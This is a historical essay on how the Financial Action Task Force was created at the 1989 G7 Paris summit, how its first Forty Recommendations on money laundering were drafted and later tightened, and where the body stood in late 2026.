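# How the Financial Action Task Force began in 1989 and became a permanent standard setter

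## What the FATF does and what existed before it

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that writes the international rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing. Terrorist financing means raising, moving or providing money for terrorists, whether or not the money comes from crime. Proliferation financing means providing money or financial services for the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies created the task force at their Paris summit in July 1989, and at first it dealt only with drug money.

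The FATF works through governments and has no police, courts or power to fine banks. Its members agree on a written standard, the FATF Recommendations, and each country then writes it into its own law. The national law requires banks, and now also casinos, estate agents and cryptocurrency exchanges, to identify their customers, keep records and report transactions that look suspicious. Some years later, experts from other countries check whether the law exists and is applied, in a review called a mutual evaluation. If they find serious gaps, the FATF may put the country on a public list.

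### Drug cash, a bank and a border

Money laundering is disguising the criminal origin of money so that its owner can use it openly. Lawyers call the crime that produced the money the predicate offence.

Suppose a cocaine dealer in Miami has $500,000 in small notes. Buying a house with cash would attract questions, so the dealer buys a restaurant instead and pays the notes into its bank account a few thousand dollars at a time, as if diners had spent them. The restaurant then pays large invoices from a consulting company abroad. The company does no consulting, and the dealer owns it through a nominee. A year later the company "lends" the dealer the money for a house. Banks carry out every transfer, and each one looks like ordinary business. Investigators call the stages of this process placement (getting the cash into a bank), layering (moving it around until it is hard to trace) and integration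 (bringing it back as apparently legitimate money).

Suppose the United States has good laws and an alert investigator, who follows the money to the foreign company. The name of the company's real owner is in a bank file in the other country. If that country has not made laundering a crime, its courts may refuse to help, because many states assist foreign prosecutors only over conduct that they also punish. If it has a strict bank secrecy law, a banker who answers the investigator's questions may be taken to court. One such country is enough for the dealer to hide the money. *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the FATF's thirtieth-anniversary history, says that drug money in the 1980s would "disappear into the financial system as soon as it crossed the border".

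A second difficulty is that each government has an incentive to wait until competing countries act too. Checking customers costs banks money and drives some deposits to countries with looser rules. A country that adopts strict rules alone therefore bears their full burden but gets only part of the benefit.

Nobody knew how much money was being laundered. The FATF cites a United Nations estimate of $300 billion in worldwide drug proceeds for 1987, and an estimate of $420 million a week for Pablo Escobar's Medellín cartel alone. In 1998 Michel Camdessus, then head of the International Monetary Fund, put laundering of every kind at 2 to 5 per cent of world output, which he offered as a probable consensus rather than a measurement. His figure is not comparable with the UN's, which covers everything traffickers earned, including cash they spent without using a bank. The estimates support little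 more than the claim that the problem was big.

### What existed by mid-1989

A few countries had laws of their own, of which those of the United States were the oldest and most complete. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made banks keep records and report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. For years many banks did not take these requirements seriously. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report about $1.2 billion in cash transactions with foreign banks and paid a $500,000 fine.

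The 1970 act also punished people for not filing reports but did not make laundering itself a crime, and a customer who split a large sum into deposits of $9,000 could argue that no report had ever been due. In 1986 Congress passed the Money Laundering Control Act, which made laundering a federal crime with a maximum sentence of twenty years and banned splitting deposits to avoid reports. The laundering offence covered the proceeds of a long list of predicate offences, not just drug trafficking. It applied to some conduct abroad, where the launderer was an American citizen or did part of the laundering in the United States, but Congress could not make banks in other countries identify their customers.

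Elsewhere, by the FATF's own account, some countries had laws in the 1980s that let the authorities pursue launderers, and many had none. Britain's Drug Trafficking Offences Act of 1986 made it a crime to help a trafficker keep the proceeds. In 1988 Australia passed a law on reporting cash transactions. Switzerland, a banking centre and one of the FATF's sixteen founding members, had no criminal offence of money laundering until August 1990.

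Bank supervisors from a dozen rich countries worked out shared standards for banks through the Basel Committee, which issued a statement of principles on money laundering in December 1988. The Committee asked banks to establish their customers' true identity, refuse transactions they had good reason to connect with laundering, train their staff, and cooperate with the police as far as local confidentiality rules allowed. The principles applied to criminal money from any source, which made them broader than most national law of the time.

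The Committee said that a supervisor's main job is to keep banks sound, not to check that each customer's business is honest. Supervisors cared about laundering because a bank that the public associates with criminals can lose the public's confidence. The Committee acknowledged that its statement had no legal force and that its effect depended on national law and practice. The clause on confidentiality was the most important limit, because a bank in a country with strong bank secrecy could follow the principles and still tell the police nothing.

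The third instrument was a treaty, the United Nations Convention against Illicit Traffic in Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances, usually called the Vienna Convention. Governments concluded it in Vienna in December 1988, the same month as the Basel statement. A country that joins must make it a crime to knowingly move or convert drug proceeds to hide where they came from, or to conceal who owns them or where they are. It must also give its courts the power to confiscate those proceeds and to order banks to produce their records. It may not refuse to act because of bank secrecy, either in its own cases or when another party asks for evidence. If both countries had joined the Convention, the Miami investigator would have a legal right to the foreign bank's file.

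The Convention does not require banks to identify customers, keep records for a set number of years, or report suspicions. A prosecutor can demand a customer's file, but nothing in the treaty ensures that the file contains a true name or that the bank reports anything that would lead a prosecutor to look. The laundering provisions also cover only drug money, not the proceeds of fraud, bribery or arms smuggling. In July 1989 the treaty was not yet in force, because it needed twenty ratifications, which it reached in time to take effect in November 1990.

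The treaty covered criminal law but not banks, and the Basel statement on banks was not binding. Only countries like the United States had combined criminal law with binding rules for banks, and only within their own borders. Neither international text provided for outside experts to visit a country and test whether its system worked. The G7 leaders met in Paris seven months after both texts appeared.

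### The FATF in late 2026

The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40. It counted 38 in its 2019 history; Saudi Arabia joined in June of that year and Indonesia in October 2023. Two of the 40 are regional organisations, the European Commission and the Gulf Cooperation Council. Russia is still listed as a member, but the other members suspended it in February 2023, a year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and it takes no part in meetings.

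Most countries apply the FATF's standard without being members. Nine regional bodies modelled on the FATF cover these countries. Moneyval, for example, covers much of Europe, and the Asia/Pacific Group covers most of Asia and the Pacific. The regional bodies carry out their own mutual evaluations and are associate members of the FATF. In 2019 the FATF put the whole network at 205 countries. Its record of the June 2026 meeting, FATF (2026), gives a looser figure of "more than 200 jurisdictions and observers". The FATF uses the word "jurisdictions" because some participants, such as Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, are not states but have their own financial laws.

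The plenary, the meeting of all members, makes the FATF's decisions by consensus. It meets three times a year; in 2026 it met in February, June and October. A president, a senior official from one of the member governments, convenes and chairs it with the help of a steering group. Presidents served for one year until 2020 and now serve for two. Each may propose priorities for the term, which the plenary must approve. Elisa de Anda Madrazo of Mexico finished her term in June 2026, and the plenary had already appointed Giles Thomson of the United Kingdom (FATF, 2026) to serve from July 2026 to June 2028. The U.S. Treasury reported that the June plenary approved the nomination of Vivek Aggarwal of India as the next vice-president.

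An executive secretary runs the secretariat in Paris and, unlike the president, is a permanent official. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) houses the secretariat, but the FATF is not part of the OECD. The members' ministers rank above the plenary. In April 2019 they gave the FATF a mandate with no end date and agreed to meet every two years.

The plenary spends much of its time on mutual evaluations. A new round has begun, and the FATF produced seven country reports under it between December 2025 and June 2026, including those on Italy, Singapore and Canada.

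The rest of the world pays more attention to the lists. The grey list contains countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses by agreed dates, and the FATF monitors their progress. The FATF's *grey list* (2026) of 19 June says explicitly that it does not call for extra checks on customers from these countries, and it warns banks against cutting off whole classes of customers. But it asks governments to take the listing into account when they assess risk. The black list contains countries against which the FATF calls for action.

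The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) shows 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June. On 30 October the plenary removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. It added none, the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒 reported in *FATF啟動虛擬資產重點審查 2027年6月起公布結果、灰名單減至18國* (2026). That leaves 18: Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, the British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam and Yemen. None of them is an FATF member in its own right, although Kuwait belongs to the Gulf Cooperation Council, which is a member.

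Monaco's case illustrates what a listing involves. In June 2024 its government made a high-level commitment to an action plan. Over the next two years, according to the FATF, Monaco gave more staff and money to the unit that receives banks' reports, sent more requests abroad to trace and seize criminal assets, and strengthened its penalties. In June 2026 the plenary judged the plan substantially complete and ordered a visit to check that the reforms were real. The FATF removed Monaco from the list in October, after two years and four months. The Congo had needed four years. Vietnam is having a harder time. Every deadline in its plan passed in May 2025, and 品傳媒 reported that the FATF will consider its next step if it sees no concrete progress by February 2027.

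The black list did not change in October and still consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) carries the notice that the US Treasury's financial crime unit sent to American financial institutions that same day. The FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only enhanced due diligence for Myanmar, meaning closer checks on customers and on where their money comes from. In the notice, the unit tells institutions to consider the FATF's position when they review their own obligations and procedures. Usually, the FATF names a country, a national authority passes the name on to banks, and the banks adjust their checks.

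The October plenary also dealt with matters well beyond drug money. It decided to review countries with significant activity in virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies, with first results due in June 2027. It approved a report that makes fraud and scams a "global priority", in the wording of Europa Press' *El GAFI saca a RDC, Costa de Marfil, Bulgaria y Mónaco* (2026).

### Dates

| Year | Event |
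|---|---|
| 1989 | The G7 summit in Paris creates the FATF, with sixteen members, to deal with drug money. |
| 1990 | The FATF issues the Forty Recommendations, its main standard. The Vienna Convention enters into force. |
| 1991 | The FATF starts to monitor whether its members carry out the Recommendations. |
| 1996 | First revision of the Forty Recommendations, which extends them beyond drug money. |
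| 2001 | After the attacks of 11 September the FATF takes on terrorist financing and issues eight Special Recommendations. |
| 2003 | Second revision of the Forty Recommendations. |
| 2004 | The FATF adds a ninth Special Recommendation, on cash that couriers carry across borders. |
| 2008 | The FATF begins work on proliferation financing and creates the office of vice-president. |
| 2012 | Third revision: the FATF merges the Special Recommendations into the main standard and adds rules on proliferation financing. |
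| 2019 | Ministers give the FATF a mandate with no end date. |
| 2026 | Giles Thomson becomes president in July. After the October plenary the grey list has 18 names and the black list three. |

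## Convening the task force: the G7 decision of July 1989 and the first sixteen members

The Paris task force was the G7's second plan for a special group on drugs. At Venice in 1987, the leaders had only looked forward to a United Nations drugs conference about to open in Vienna, according to their statement in the G7 Research Group's archive. At Toronto in June 1988, they called for better cooperation to trace and confiscate traffickers' money and looked forward to the Vienna Convention, according to the World and Japan Database's copy of the *Political Declaration, Narcotics* (1988). In the same text they supported an American plan for a special task force to deal with every kind of cooperation against narcotics. Zagaris (1988), in *Toronto Summit Calls for Enforcement Initiatives on Drugs and Terrorism*, reported that this task force would be at ministerial level. The leaders did not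 mention it in the drugs passage of their Paris declaration a year later.

Between the two summits, drugs moved from foreign ministries towards finance ministries. The Toronto paragraphs on drugs were part of a political declaration. In February 1989 Nigel Wicks, the British Treasury official who prepared summits for Margaret Thatcher, still listed drugs under foreign policy, close to terrorism. In *Paris Economic Summit* (Wicks, 1989), he advised her to keep them on the agenda, and a recent letter led him to think that President Mitterrand wanted the same. By July the French finance minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, had put laundering on the programme for the finance ministers' dinner on the first evening, and the text on drugs was in the draft economic declaration. This may partly explain why the new group became a financial one.

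### The text of 16 July 1989

The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, discussed a first draft of the declaration on the weekend before the summit. Their one disagreement on drugs was over the scope of a group of experts. The United States wanted the group to be able to consider what Wicks (1989), in *The Bicentennial Celebrations and the Paris Economic Summit*, called "virtually all aspects of the drug problems", while others wanted it to concentrate on money laundering. Britain preferred the narrower task but "could probably go along with" the American text. The sherpas left the American wording in square brackets, the usual sign that a phrase is still in dispute, but it was gone a week later.

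| | Draft of 9 July | Declaration of 16 July |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "special group of experts" | "financial action task force" |
| Subject | Laundering, plus disputed American words on stemming "the flow of illegal drugs" | Laundering through banks and other financial institutions |
| Changes to law | "revisions of laws and regulations" | "adaptation of the legal and regulatory systems" |
| First meeting | France calls it | France calls it |
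| Deadline | None | April 1990 |

In the last of eight measures against drugs in paragraph 53 of the declaration (full text at The American Presidency Project), the leaders resolved to set up a financial action task force drawn from their own governments and "other countries interested in these problems". The task force was "to assess the results of cooperation already undertaken" to keep launderers out of the financial system, and "to consider additional preventive efforts in this field", including legal changes to help courts in different countries assist each other. France would call the first meeting, and the report was due by April 1990.

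The review of existing cooperation could not take long because there were few results to assess. The Vienna Convention and the Basel principles were both seven months old, and the Convention was not yet in force.

The second job, prevention, was larger. It required rules for banks, which the Vienna Convention lacked. The leaders also included judicial assistance, which justice ministries and courts handle. One group could therefore work on banking rules and criminal law together, which neither the Convention's negotiators nor the Basel Committee had done.

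The deadline was added to the text during the last week. It gave the group nine months, which was enough time for a report but too little for a treaty. It also fell before the next summit, which President Bush had offered to host.

The leaders gave the group no budget, no staff, no list of members, no power to make rules and no task after April 1990. The word "recommend" does not occur in the passage. Thatcher added it in *HC Stmnt*, her report to the House of Commons on the summit, where she said that the group would "investigate, and recommend measures to prevent, money laundering". The Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat* also told readers to expect recommendations by April. In its 2019 history, the FATF adds a task that the leaders did not mention, examining laundering techniques. This is a fair reading, since nobody can advise on prevention without knowing how launderers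 work, but it is wider than the text.

Few people in Paris probably thought they were founding a lasting institution. The 22-page communiqué devoted ten pages to the environment and a few lines to the task force. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the task force near the end of its report, as one of two further actions that the leaders thought would prove important. The other was a call for cooperation against insider trading.

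### Who was invited and who was not

The eight summit participants (the G7 countries and the European Commission) were members from the start. Eight more countries joined them: Australia, Austria, Belgium, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. According to the summary of the task force's first report (FATF 1990), these countries were invited because the group wanted more expertise and the views of countries that were particularly concerned by laundering or had particular experience in fighting it.

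The FATF gives these reasons for all eight together, so the reason for including each country is partly guesswork. Australia had passed its law on reporting cash transactions only a year earlier and could count as experienced. Foreigners kept money in Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria because of bank secrecy. Existing cooperation probably mattered as well. All twelve countries then represented on the Basel Committee were in the new task force, and the only other countries in it were Australia, Austria and Spain.

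The secrecy centres were the most useful of the additions. An agreement between the United States, Britain and France does little for an American investigator if the bank records are in Switzerland. Officials from Switzerland and Luxembourg also knew which parts of their secrecy laws a government could change and which parts its parliament would defend. A country that has helped to write a rule finds it harder to dismiss it later as a foreign imposition. But membership let these same officials argue for weaker language during the drafting.

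How far membership changed these countries is harder to establish. Switzerland made laundering a crime in August 1990, four months after the first report, but a law takes longer than that to prepare, and the dates alone do not show that the task force caused it. Switzerland's later role in the task force is better evidence of its commitment. According to FATF, Switzerland took over the presidency from France in June 1991, the first time the post rotated.

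No country from Latin America or Africa took part, and Japan was the only one from Asia. The coca-growing countries Colombia, Peru and Bolivia were missing, although in paragraph 52 the leaders had urged countries with large drug production to join their efforts. Panama, the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and Singapore were also missing, although launderers might turn to them if Zurich became harder to use. Britain had influence in Hong Kong and the Cayman Islands because it governed them, but neither had its own seat.

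The leaders of many poorer countries were in Paris that weekend for the bicentenary of the French Revolution. Wicks noted that the presidents of Mexico, the Philippines, Egypt and Bangladesh, with a group of Latin American countries, had asked the French to arrange a joint meeting with the summit leaders. The French declined, saying that the celebrations and the summit were separate events. The request was not specifically about drugs, but it shows that the group was kept small by choice and that people outside it had asked to be heard.

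The eight additional governments also complicate the question of who founded the FATF. Its 2019 mandate credits the ministers of its members, while its history from the same year credits the leaders of the G7. The record shows that the leaders decided the group should exist, as the history says. But they could not enrol Sweden or Austria, whose governments had to accept the invitation. The mandate's version also suits a body in which members that joined later have the same standing as the G7.

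### From mandate to report

France held the presidency from July 1989, and Denis Samuel-Lajeunesse was the first president. Zagaris (1989), in *G-7 Financial Action Task Force Prepares for Recommendations*, dates the first meeting to 18 September, nine weeks after the summit. He wrote that the members hoped to complete the "first phase" of their work by April, although the leaders had not provided for a second phase.

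The members divided the work among three groups. The first dealt with the statistics and methods of laundering, the second with legal questions, and the third with administrative and financial cooperation. This division follows the FATF's summary of the 1990 report. The FATF's 2019 history instead describes one group on how criminals launder money, one on existing treaties and national programmes, and one on new measures. That description seems to come from the three parts of the report, which cover those subjects. The summary is closer to the events and is probably right.

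Dividing the groups by profession allowed all three to start at once. Police and customs officers could work on methods, lawyers from justice ministries on offences and extradition, and finance officials and bank supervisors on what banks should do. If the groups had matched the chapters, the third would have had to wait for the other two before it could propose anything. The Toronto plan had envisaged ministers, but the people who did the work in 1989 and 1990 were what John Major called "experts".

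Major, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, described the result to Parliament on 19 April 1990, the day of publication. His answer appears in Hansard (1990), the record of British parliamentary debates. He listed fifteen countries and, separately, the European Commission, which together made up the FATF's sixteen members. He also named three organisations that contributed without being members: the OECD, the International Monetary Fund and the Bank for International Settlements, the central banks' bank in Basel. He said the United Kingdom had played "a leading role".

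FATF's *Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1990) was 36 pages long and was finished seven months after the first meeting and nine months after the summit. The task force worked quickly partly because its task was narrow and it had few members, and partly because the Vienna Convention already defined the offence and the Basel Committee had already written down what a careful bank should do.

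### The United Nations, the Basel Committee or a treaty

The G7 could have given the work to an existing body or started negotiations on a second treaty. Both options had advantages.

Nearly every country belonged to the United Nations, including the drug producers and most of the offshore centres, and its members had just succeeded in negotiating the Vienna Convention. In February 1989, British officials made a general case for the UN that could also have applied to drug money, in a paper on climate change attached to Wicks's letter. They argued that the UN system is "the obvious focus for action" on problems that need worldwide coverage, and that new institutions only duplicate existing ones.

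The leaders did use the UN for much of their drugs policy. In the same paragraph that created the task force, they promised the UN more resources, supported its programmes to replace drug crops and called for prompt ratification of the Convention. While the task force was at work, a special session of the UN in New York adopted a political declaration and a global programme of action on drugs, as a minister told Parliament in March 1990 (Hansard 1990). But the UN could not easily act quickly. Nearly two years passed between the Convention's adoption and its entry into force. A universal body would also have had to bargain over bank secrecy with many more governments that earned money from it than the three or so in the task force.

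The Basel Committee, by contrast, was small and expert, and its members already supervised the banks in question. It would have been a sensible choice for writing rules on identifying customers. But bank supervisors cannot create a criminal offence, change the law on extradition or order a court to help a foreign prosecutor. The leaders needed justice ministries for the changes they wanted in "judicial assistance". The Committee had also said that policing customers was not its main job.

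A new treaty would have been binding. This mattered most for bank secrecy, because a banker who breaks a secrecy law needs a legal defence, which a recommendation does not provide. The leaders kept the option of a treaty open by resolving to conclude further bilateral or multilateral agreements on tracing and seizing drug money. But most governments had not yet ratified the treaty they had just signed, and a second negotiation on an overlapping subject would have given them a reason to delay ratification.

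Bilateral agreements were quicker but did not form a system. Major reported in April 1990 that Britain had signed agreements with thirteen countries on tracing and confiscating drug proceeds. Covering every pair among the task force's fifteen countries would have required 105 agreements.

### Why a small club?

*The History of Fighting Financial Crime*, a research plan of the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, calls the FATF's historical roots "underexplored and, at times, contested".

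The leaders ordered a report from the task force, and they may have agreed to create it largely because they did not think they were choosing a regulator. At the same summit, France wanted a new international institution for the environment. British officials had described the idea in February as a supranational body that could punish countries for breaking environmental standards. Britain and the United States resisted, and the declaration said only that "some of us" thought a new institution within the UN might be worth considering. Thatcher told the Commons with approval that the summit preferred existing bodies to new ones, on both the environment and debt, and in the same speech she welcomed the task force. It would report in nine months and had no charter or budget, so it was evidently not the kind of new body she objected to. The two proposals differed in cost and subject as well as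 permanence, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Political scientists have usually looked for deeper causes, most often American pressure. Beth Simmons argued in 2001 that the dominant financial centre wants strict rules on laundering while smaller centres profit from lax ones, so common rules come about only under pressure. Much in the record supports a leading American role. The United States had the oldest laws, and the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Hails U.S.-Soviet Ties, Urges Rise in Trade* credits it with suggesting the Toronto task force. Congress had also told the Treasury, in the Anti-Drug Abuse Act of 1988, to negotiate with other countries over records of large cash transactions in dollars, and had threatened to exclude the banks of uncooperative countries from the dollar payment system.

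The British file from July 1989 complicates this account. It shows that the United States asked for a group on drugs in general, while other governments held out for a group on money and got it. France called the meetings and held the chair for two years. American pressure therefore helps to explain why a group was created, but not why it was a financial one. The file records only one weekend of drafting, as a British official saw it, and does not show who first proposed the experts or what the United States had said to other governments beforehand.

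A second explanation is that governments feared losing deposits to countries with looser rules. By acting as a group, the main competitors could all tighten their rules at once. The membership fits this well, since the G7 deliberately included Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria. The absence of Hong Kong, Singapore and the Caribbean fits less well, since deposits could just as easily have gone there. The governments also didn't give this reason at the time. The FATF cited expertise and concern, while Thatcher talked about crack, saying in an interview in the archive of the Margaret Thatcher Foundation that the drug was "flooding the American market" and that every financial institution had to help. Governments seldom admit to worrying about their banks' profits, so their silence proves little, but the argument rests on the list of members rather than on any known statement.

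In a 2007 article, the German political scientist Rainer Hülsse questioned the starting point of both explanations, the common assumption that a global problem comes first and global governance follows. He argued that somebody has to persuade governments that there is a problem, that it is global and that it calls for common rules. On this view, the demand for a body like the FATF had to be created, and the FATF itself created much of it.

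The drafting history gives him some support. At the Toronto summit, money laundering took up half a sentence at the end of a paragraph on drugs. On 9 July 1989 it was still uncertain whether the experts would treat laundering as the problem itself or as one aspect of a larger one, and the removal of a bracket from the draft settled this. Nobody had a reliable figure for the scale of laundering. The task force's members asked one of their three working groups to find out, after the G7 leaders had already decided that laundering needed action.

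But the American and British laws of 1986, the Basel principles and the Vienna Convention show that concern about money laundering predated the task force. Hülsse's argument works better for what came afterwards. In 1989 most governments saw laundering as part of the drug trade. To treat it as a danger to the financial system that required the same rules in every country, they needed a text that defined it that way, and the sixteen members had until April 1990 to write one.

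## Writing the first standard: the Forty Recommendations of 1990

The task force gave the G7 forty numbered recommendations, most of them one or two sentences long. In an answer recorded in Hansard (1990), John Major said that they had "no formal legal status", that his government fully endorsed them, and that the priority now was to carry them out in every participating country. A government that ignored them would not break a treaty, but it would have to explain itself to the fifteen other members that had agreed to them.

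### The four parts

Recommendations 1 to 3 form the general framework. Countries should ratify and carry out the Vienna Convention, stop bank secrecy laws from obstructing the other recommendations, and cooperate more on investigations, prosecutions and extradition. The secrecy provision was the hardest for Switzerland, Luxembourg and Austria. They could keep bank secrecy but needed exceptions wherever it prevented a bank from following the other recommendations.

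Recommendations 4 to 8 deal with national criminal law. Each country should make it a crime to launder drug money, and should consider covering the proceeds of other crimes. Courts should be able to infer from the facts that a defendant knew where the money came from, since launderers seldom admit it. Companies as well as their employees should face criminal liability where possible. Courts should also be able to freeze and confiscate laundered property or other property of the same value. For example, if a dealer has gambled away $500,000 of drug money, a court could take $500,000 of the value of a house the dealer bought with legal income.

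Recommendations 9 to 29, on the financial system, make up more than half the list. They cover what banks should know about their customers, what they should do when something looks suspicious, how they should treat business from countries with weak rules, and what their supervisors should check. The members wanted these rules to apply to other financial firms as well, because launderers shut out of banks would try currency exchange offices.

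Recommendations 30 to 40 concern cooperation between countries. Some cover statistics and the exchange of information on suspicious transactions. Others cover legal assistance, such as obtaining bank records for a foreign prosecutor, seizing assets at another country's request, deciding which country should try a case, and extradition.

### What a bank had to do

Recommendations 12 to 20 contain the main practical measures. In the earlier example, a Miami dealer pays drug cash into a restaurant's account and sends it on to a consulting company abroad.

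Under the Forty Recommendations, the restaurant's bank should first know whose account it is. Banks should not keep anonymous accounts or accounts in obviously fictitious names. They should identify customers from an official or other reliable document when they open an account, rent out a safe-deposit box or handle a large cash transaction. The foreign bank has a harder task, because its customer is a company that a nominee holds for the dealer. It should take reasonable measures to find out who is behind a transaction, but only if it doubts that the customer is acting for itself. It has an obvious reason for doubt if the company does no business in the country where it is registered.

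Both banks should then keep records for at least five years. Transaction records must be detailed enough for an investigator to reconstruct each payment, including the amount and currency. Banks should keep copies of passports and other identity papers for at least five years after the customer closes the account. Financial investigations often start late, and in the Miami example, the "loan" that pays for the house arrives a year after the cash went into the restaurant's account. This rule ensured that banks still had the files that the Vienna Convention gave prosecutors the right to demand.

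Identity papers alone would not expose the dealer, who really does own the restaurant. The Forty Recommendations therefore called on banks to pay special attention to complex, unusually large or oddly patterned transactions with no apparent economic or lawful purpose. One example would be a small restaurant depositing far more cash than it could earn from its tables and sending most of it to a foreign consultant. Banks were to look into the background of such transactions as far as possible and record their findings in writing. Supervisors could also use that record to check whether the bank had investigated.

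If the bank suspects that the money comes from crime, it can report this to the authorities. Recommendation 16 protects the bank and its staff from criminal and civil liability when they report in good faith, even if they did not know which crime was involved or no crime had occurred. This protection mattered as much as the report in a country with strong bank secrecy. Bank staff should not warn the customer, and the bank should follow any instructions from the authorities.

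Under Recommendation 19, a bank that suspected a customer but had no duty to report it should refuse to help, end the relationship and close the account. This kept the bank from handling suspect money, but the customer could move to another bank and the police would learn nothing. In its review of 1992 to 1999, the FATF preferred that banks report the transaction and then follow the instructions of the financial intelligence unit, the national office that receives such reports.

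Recommendation 20 requires banks to support these duties with internal procedures, staff training and an audit to test the system. The FATF went beyond the Basel principles by adding a fixed period for keeping records, a written examination of unusual transactions, and legal protection for people who report suspicions. Bank supervisors could not have created that legal protection on their own.

### How sixteen members agreed within months

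The members saved time by borrowing from the Vienna Convention. Three of the five recommendations on criminal law repeat, in firm wording, what the Convention says about the offence, the launderer's knowledge and confiscation. The other two go further than the Convention required, but countries only had to "consider" action on crimes besides drug trafficking, and had to act on the liability of companies only "where possible".

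The Recommendations let members with different systems keep them. Banks had to identify customers, but a country could impose this requirement by law, regulation, an agreement between banks and their supervisor, or an agreement among the banks themselves. Swiss banks had checked identities under an agreement with their central bank since 1977, so Switzerland did not need a new law to meet the requirement.

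The most important choice was to recommend that governments ensure banks were "permitted or required" to report their suspicions. FATF's *Annual Report 1991-1992* (1992) records that two years later, about a quarter of the members, by then a larger group, required financial institutions to report. Some only permitted it, and others still forbade it. Most governments would have had to change their law if the text had said only "required", but under the agreed wording only those that banned reports had to. The compromise removed the worst obstacle, a legal ban on telling the police, and left open whether reporting should be mandatory.

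The members handled five other questions by putting off the decision:

| Recommendation | What the members left open |
|---|---|
| 11 | Which businesses other than banks the rules should cover. A working group was to look into a common minimum list. |
| 23 | Whether to monitor cash at borders |
| 24 | Whether banks should report every cash transaction above a fixed amount |
| 30 | Whether governments should record international flows of cash |
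| 31 | Which international bodies should collect and share news of laundering methods |

Countries disagreed over whether banks should report every large cash transaction. The United States and Australia required such reports even when nothing seemed suspicious. Britain, according to the FATF, preferred to spend its resources on suspicious cases rather than on routine reports. The American method catches customers whom no bank clerk would suspect, but it also produces many reports about shops and restaurants that simply take a lot of cash. Recommendation 24 committed countries only to consider whether such a system would be feasible and useful.

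A fourth reason for the speed was that members agreed early not to demand identical laws. FATF's revised text, *The Forty Recommendations of the Financial Action Task Force on Money Laundering* (1996), says in its introduction that members recognised "from the outset" that countries with different legal and financial systems could not all take the same measures, and it calls the recommendations principles for action. In 1992 the FATF described the original forty as "the best possible result that could be achieved at that time", also admitting that some members had wanted more.

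### How firm was the text?

Sorting the forty recommendations by strength of wording shows roughly where the members agreed. In the table below, a recommendation counts as "consider or study" if its main point is that somebody should think about or examine a measure (5, 11, 23, 24, 30 and 39). It counts as "softened" if it calls for action but adds words of possibility, effort, encouragement or choice, such as "where possible", "try to ensure" or "permitted or required" (3, 7, 10, 15 to 18, 21, 22, 25, 31 to 33, 35, 36 and 40). The rest are "firm".

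| Part | Firm | Softened | Consider or study |
|---|---|---|---|
| General framework (1–3) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| National criminal law (4–8) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Financial system (9–29) | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| International cooperation (30–40) | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 16 | 6 |

Another reader might classify three or four borderline cases differently. Recommendation 12, for example, counts as firm although it offers a choice of legal methods, because every method requires the bank to identify its customer. Recommendation 15 counts as softened because it requires banks to look into unusual transactions only "as far as possible".

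Fewer than half of the forty recommendations are firm, and the section on cooperation between countries is the weakest, with three firm recommendations out of eleven. This is surprising for a group that governments created because drug money crossed borders. It is probably because members could tell their banks what to do more easily than they could promise what their courts would do for a foreign prosecutor. The Vienna Convention also already covered much of this cooperation for drug cases. The FATF reported that even in 1992, fewer than half of its members had treaties or other agreements that specifically provided for cooperation over money laundering.

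Even a firmly worded recommendation could be vague. Banks had to identify people who made "large" cash transactions, but the members set no amount. The FATF calculated that by the end of the decade the threshold was about $4,000 in Turkey, between $10,000 and $15,000 in most of western Europe, and $300,000 in Japan. Hong Kong let each bank set its own. All of them could say they had a rule for large transactions, although the FATF told Japan its threshold was too high.

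### From an option to a duty: the rule on reporting

The reporting rule of 1990 went through three revisions:

| Version | Number | What countries should do | When a bank should report | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 16 | Permit or require banks to report | It suspects that money comes from crime | The competent authorities |
| 1996 | 15 | Require banks to report | The same | The competent authorities |
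| 2003 | 13 | Require it directly, by law or regulation | It suspects, or has reasonable grounds to suspect, a link to crime or terrorist financing | The financial intelligence unit |
| 2012 | 20 | Require it by law | The same as in 2003 | The financial intelligence unit |

In 1996 the members deleted the words "permitted or" from the recommendation on reporting suspicions, which removed the right to run a voluntary reporting system. They also dropped the old Recommendation 19 on closing the accounts of suspected customers, which had been written for banks with no duty to report. They made the protection for people who report in good faith a separate recommendation.

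Before 2003, a banker who had noticed nothing could truthfully say that he did not "suspect" anything. The 2003 change added the test of "reasonable grounds", so what a competent banker would have noticed also mattered. The restaurant's bank could no longer excuse itself by saying that nobody had thought about the deposits.

By 2012 the law itself had to contain the duty to report. The FATF's note on the rule calls for a "direct mandatory obligation" that includes transactions a customer attempts but does not complete. An indirect duty is not enough, so a country cannot, for instance, rely on bankers to report because they fear prosecution as the launderer's accomplices. The crimes covered must include at least those that the FATF requires every country to treat as predicate offences.

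All four versions use the verb "should", and the FATF never claimed the power to write "must". It tightened the rule by changing what governments should do. The rule first let them choose between a voluntary and a mandatory system, then called for a mandatory one, and later specified its legal form as well.

The 1990 text had kept every member in the group by letting each country choose whether to make reporting compulsory. Many countries did so in national law before the FATF changed its text in 1996. The European Community had adopted a directive on money laundering in 1991, and 18 of the FATF's member governments belonged to the Community or to the wider European Economic Area then taking shape. The FATF expected all 18 to have to comply with the directive before January 1993, and its evaluation of Sweden noted that the directive should bring in mandatory reporting there. When the FATF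 made reporting compulsory in 1996, it was therefore asking most of its European members for something that binding European law already required.

### What prompted the revisions of 1996 and 2003

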